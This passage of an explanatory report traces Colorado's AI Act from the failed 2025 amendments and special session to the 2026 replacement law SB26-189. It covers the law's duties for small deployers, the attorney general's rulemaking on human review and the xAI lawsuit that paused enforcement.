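The Colorado Sun quoted Chris Erickson, cofounder of the Denver venture capital firm Range Ventures, who granted that the first few years brought some relief but said that the burden "does ramp up pretty significantly" and would end up on companies of "a pretty small size". He was right that the bill would reach smaller companies over time. But the existing Act would have required a company with 100 employees to have a risk-management program from February 2026, so the falling thresholds were a burden only compared with having no law.

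Bryan Leach, chief executive of Ibotta, went further and said the bill "substantially heightens the costs and administrative burdens on small businesses". This claim is hard to reconcile with the repeal of two duties and the higher limits, though the longer notices, the rule for corporate groups and the apparent return of the impact assessment partly support it. Leach also accused Rodriguez of abandoning the commitments in the June 2024 letter and wanted a one-year delay of the original Act.

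Dan Murray, who founded the Rocky Mountain AI Interest Group and had led a group to testify against the Act in 2024, liked the bill. He wrote that it "softens the original law while preserving targeted consumer protections". Other members of his group mostly welcomed the help for small companies but found it hard to tell how the bill would work in practice, a fair complaint given its overlapping dates and exemptions.

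Vivek Krishnamurthy, a University of Colorado law professor who had served on the task force, thought the bill seemed to address all the concerns business had raised. He saw nothing in it that was "a win for people who want more algorithmic accountability". Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said industry had got "nearly all of the changes it wanted" and public interest groups "only a fraction". He still thought the law's foundation remained strong and that this might be "the best we can get right now". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports called it "a quintessential compromise bill".

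### The hearing on May 5

The Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee held the bill's only hearing a week after its introduction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of them in favor. Four representatives of the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed it. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments, and the Colorado AFL-CIO, a labor federation, was neutral. One of the opponents, Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai, had asked for a higher headcount limit, which the bill provided only for deployers.

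The employee thresholds may already have been removed by then. Rodriguez arrived with a "strike below" amendment, which replaces the body of a bill. According to KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), he planned to move the Act's start date from February to April 14, 2026, to allow more time for talks. Brittany Morris Saunders, the technology association's president, asked for a delay to the end of 2026 instead. When Rodriguez asked her whether the bill was an improvement, she replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments rather than opposed the bill.

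Most of the reported objections had little to do with headcount. McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025) reports that stakeholders still found the definition of a consequential decision too broad, the monitoring and disclosure rules technically unworkable and the notices too intrusive. Jenifer Waller of the bankers' association argued that banks would have to send a notice each time they blocked a card payment for fraud. A higher employee limit would have resolved none of these objections, since exempt deployers still owed notices. Seth Sternberg of Honor called the bill "a last-minute, poorly executed patch".

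Kjersten Forseth, the AFL-CIO's lobbyist, told the committee that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still objected because technology companies could not agree among themselves. Rodriguez concluded that "both sides were not happy with the bill". After the committee rejected an amendment from Senator Baisley 4–3, Rodriguez himself moved to postpone the bill indefinitely, which kills a bill in committee. The motion passed 5–2.

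KUNC reports that the decision appeared to surprise Governor Polis. Later that day he, Attorney General Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. But the Senate would have had to vote on the bill twice that Monday for it to pass before the session ended on Wednesday, and the Senate had moved on to other business. The 2024 exemption kept its limit of 50 employees, and the Act kept its start date of February 1, 2026.

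## The 2025 special session and the 2026 law without an exemption

Legislators returned to the Act in a special session in August 2025, less than six months before its start date. Representative Weinberg introduced *House Bill 25B-1009*, which would have entirely exempted any business with fewer than 250 employees or with less than $5 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It would also have exempted local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents.

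### A release from the whole Act

The bill joined the two tests with "or", so a business had to pass only one. A hedge fund with 30 employees and $200 million in revenue would have been exempt, and so would a startup with 300 employees and no sales yet. The headcount test alone would have exempted most of the state's employers, and the revenue test would probably have added few more. A firm with 250 employees and less than $5 million in revenue takes in under $20,000 per employee, which is rare outside young startups and firms that rely on part-time or seasonal staff.

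The 2024 exemption relieved small deployers of three of the Act's duties. Weinberg's bill would have relieved exempt businesses of all of them, including the duties to provide notices, give reasons for a refusal and use reasonable care. The bill also dropped every condition about training data and intended uses.

The exemption covered developers as well as deployers. Titone's Pied Piper would have been exempt, and so would a 40-person vendor that sold a hiring tool to hundreds of small employers. In most of those sales, neither the vendor nor the employer would have had any duty under the Act. Some task force members had warned in January about this kind of gap in accountability.

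For businesses above both limits, the bill would have moved the start date to August 1, 2027, and cut the list of consequential decisions to employment and public safety. The Act would then not have covered tools that scored tenants or borrowers, whatever the size of the business, so the size tests would have mattered mainly to employers and vendors of hiring tools.

Weinberg had no Senate sponsor. Open States' *HB 25B-1009* (2025) records that the House Committee on Business Affairs and Labor postponed the bill indefinitely on August 21, the day he introduced it. Another bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning implementing consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have applied the state's general consumer protection statute to AI systems and let the attorney general bring claims against developers and deployers. Only Senate Bill 25B-004 passed,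 and its final version only delayed the Act from February 1 to June 30, 2026, leaving the exemption unchanged.

### The 2026 law

Governor Polis then convened a working group to revise the Act. The group's proposal would let deployers combine their notices with those that federal credit laws already require, and would require three years of records, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. The final law included both provisions.

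Senator Rodriguez was also a prime sponsor of the Act's replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. According to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), Rodriguez and his cosponsors introduced it on May 1, 2026, the Senate passed it 34–1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57–6 on May 9. Polis signed it on May 14. Legislators adopted six amendments, and the enacted law has no exemption based on size.

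The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to automated decision-making technology that processes personal data and materially influences a consequential decision ("covered ADMT"). An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking applicants. The law repealed the risk-management program, the impact assessment and the website statement for everyone, along with the duty of care and the reports to the attorney general.

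A deployer with 30 employees will owe the same duties as one with 30,000. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets them out:

- **Notice before use.** The deployer must say that it uses covered ADMT in the decision and how to get more information. A prominent public notice is enough, such as one on the page where people apply.
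- **An explanation after an adverse outcome.** Within 30 days, the deployer must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain how to ask for more information and what rights the person has. Much worse terms, such as a price high enough to keep someone out, can count as an adverse outcome too.
- **Access and correction.** The person can ask for the personal data behind the decision and have factual errors corrected. Scores and predictions are not open to correction.
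- **Human review.** The person can ask for reconsideration by someone with the training and authority to change the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".
- **Records.** The deployer must keep records that demonstrate its compliance for at least three years.

### A small deployer's duties in 2024 and 2026

| Duty | Exempt deployer, 2024 Act | Any deployer, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Owed | None |
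| Risk-management program, impact assessment, website statement | Lifted | None |
| Notice before a decision | Owed, including the tool's purpose | Owed, but a short public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Owed, with no fixed deadline | Owed within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Owed | Owed |
| Human review | Owed where technically feasible | Owed where commercially reasonable |
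| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Owed | None |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Owed | None under this law |
| Records of compliance | No general duty | Owed for three years |

The repeal of the requirements for a risk management program, an impact assessment and a website statement helped deployers with 50 or more employees, and small deployers that had lost the exemption by training a tool on their own data. Exempt deployers gained nothing from it, because those requirements would not have applied to them.

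A 30-person firm that met all the conditions for the 2024 exemption still benefits from the 2026 law in other ways. It no longer has a duty of care that might have required it to test a tool it did not build, and it does not have to report its own discrimination to the state. Until 2030, the attorney general must give it 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This period is more useful to a small firm than the 2024 Act's defense for businesses that fixed their own violations.

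A firm's duties after a refusal are no lighter than before, and the deadline and record-keeping requirement are new. A firm can write its public notice once, but it has to explain each adverse outcome separately, so the burden now depends much more on how many people it refuses than on how many it employs. A ten-person firm that turns down 5,000 applicants a year must give 5,000 explanations, while a hospital chain that uses a tool to fill 50 jobs might have to give a few hundred.

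The standard for human review could help a small firm because it lets a deployer argue that a review would cost too much, which the earlier wording, "technically feasible," did not obviously allow. It could also hurt a small firm because the reviewer must consider the relevant evidence, avoid simply deferring to the tool, and know enough about the tool's inputs and limits to judge its output. A small firm will need the vendor's help to understand those inputs and limits. The law requires developers to supply instructions for human review and the information deployers need for their disclosures. It has no exemption for small developers either.

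Under the 2024 Act, the property manager with 30 employees from the earlier example would have lost its exemption by tuning the tool on its eviction records. Under the 2026 law, the tuning adds no deployer duties. It would probably not make the manager a developer either, since a modification now counts only if it materially changes the tool's intended or documented use, and the manager still uses the tool to score tenants. Hiring a fiftieth employee does not change the manager's duties either.

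If the tuned tool discriminates, the manager can still face a claim under existing civil rights law and would share liability with the vendor according to fault. The vendor is generally not liable for uses it did not intend or document. Under the 2024 law, a small business that used a tool in other ways would have lost its exemption, and now it risks bearing all the liability. The new law also voids contract clauses that would make the vendor pay for the business's own discrimination.

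### Why the law has no size exemption

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* gives the fullest account of the reasons. It attributes the shorter notices and narrower rights to Polis's goal of reducing the burden on small businesses, and suggests that the smaller number of exemptions may reflect pressure from consumer advocates. On this account, small businesses got lighter duties and the public interest groups got a law that applies to businesses of every size, as each had wanted since 2024.

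A simpler reason for the lack of an exemption is that the 2026 law dropped all three duties that the 2024 exemption had lifted. A new exemption would have had to remove the notices, explanations or reviews, which even the 2024 Act had required of the smallest deployers. The new law relies on existing discrimination claims to deter the harm that the old duties were meant to prevent, but without an explanation, an applicant may never learn that there was a tool to challenge.

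The Future of Privacy Forum adds that startups may prefer this arrangement because they would rather risk an occasional lawsuit than spend scarce money on compliance that might never matter. This is plausible for a venture-backed software company but less so for a small landlord, who may have no lawyer and little willingness to take legal risks, and who has lost the presumption of reasonable care that came with following the 2024 rules.

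California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but they don't cover every business. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover a business only if it has more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, handles the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. The 30-person property manager would probably fall below all three thresholds, but Colorado's law covers it, along with nonprofits.

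### The attorney general's rules

The legislature left many details to Attorney General Weiser, who had to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists informal comments until July 13, 2026, a first draft on August 11, and a hearing on October 26.

For small deployers, the most important gap was the meaning of "commercially reasonable". In May, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law firm's blog, had listed it among the law's unanswered questions and called the review requirement unworkable for consumer lending. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), proposed seven factors, including "the Deployer's size and capacity", the harm to the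 person, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. Under the draft, no factor was decisive, and the deployer had to prove its case with specific evidence.

Being small would not have helped a landlord much under this draft. The draft presumed that a review was reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. The deployer could rebut this only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome. In one of the draft's examples, a property management company declines to renew a lease because a tool predicts that the tenant will miss rent, and the presumption applies because housing is a basic need. In another, a shop turns down a customer for a store credit card, and the reviewer could stop after checking that the tool had worked properly and that the customer's credit score was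 too low.

Other parts of the August draft would have been harder for a small office than for a large one:

- The reviewer had to be someone who had not made the original decision and did not report to the person who had, "whenever feasible". In a firm where the owner decides, everyone else reports to the owner.
- The deployer had to finish the review within 45 days without using ADMT, and keep a record of the reviewer's training and written reasons.
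- If a person asked, the deployer had to name each source of the data, including any data broker and the broker's own source.
- A deployer that could not accurately explain why the tool had contributed to a refusal was in violation.

The duty to explain the main reasons for a decision would have been a particular problem for a business that buys its tools. The law excuses a deployer from giving certain details about the tool and its data if the developer never supplied them, but the draft had no similar exception for the main reasons. A small business would therefore have needed to check, before buying, that the vendor could supply reasons for individual scores.

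The draft did make compliance easier in some cases. A landlord that already sends a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit and background reports, could add Colorado's extra information to it. A deployer with only one way to contact an applicant could use just that one, although the draft otherwise required two.

The department published a revised draft on October 6. In a letter for the hearing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked that no duty under the rules apply until at least twelve months after the final text. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the department's reply to earlier requests for more time, in which it said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapted. Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind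 the attorney general later, and that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. The second objection has some merit, because neither side had produced a good figure in two years of argument about costs to small firms.

Technology, banking and other business groups made similar requests on October 26, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. The three groups called the proposals a positive step, but EPIC counsel Kara Williams testified that many would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

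The attorney general adopted final rules on November 19, according to the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). They presume that a score, ranking or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if the deployer reviewed it before or while deciding. A deployer can rebut the presumption, but Staney expects this to require evidence of what else the decision-maker looked at, how much time they had and whether they could disagree with the tool.

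The presumption in the 2026 rules makes it harder for deployers to avoid duties by adding a human, as the failed 2025 bill would have let them do. The property manager's leasing staff trigger the presumption when they look at the score. A small office that keeps no notes on individual applications will struggle to show that the score made no difference, and may find it cheaper to send the explanations.

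### The xAI lawsuit

It is uncertain when the state can enforce any of this. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the constitutionality of the 2024 Act in federal court. The attorney general joined xAI in asking for a pause, and the court barred him from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations that occur no later than 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the order also covers any law that replaced the Act in the 2026 session, so it extends to Senate Bill 26-189.

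*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 8 that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. If the court has not ruled by January 1, 2027, the duties will take effect but no one will be able to enforce them, since only the attorney general has that power. The order's wording also appears to prevent later enforcement against violations committed during the pause. A small deployer that sends no explanations in January might therefore never face a penalty under this law, but a rejected applicant could still sue it for discrimination under the older civil rights statutes.
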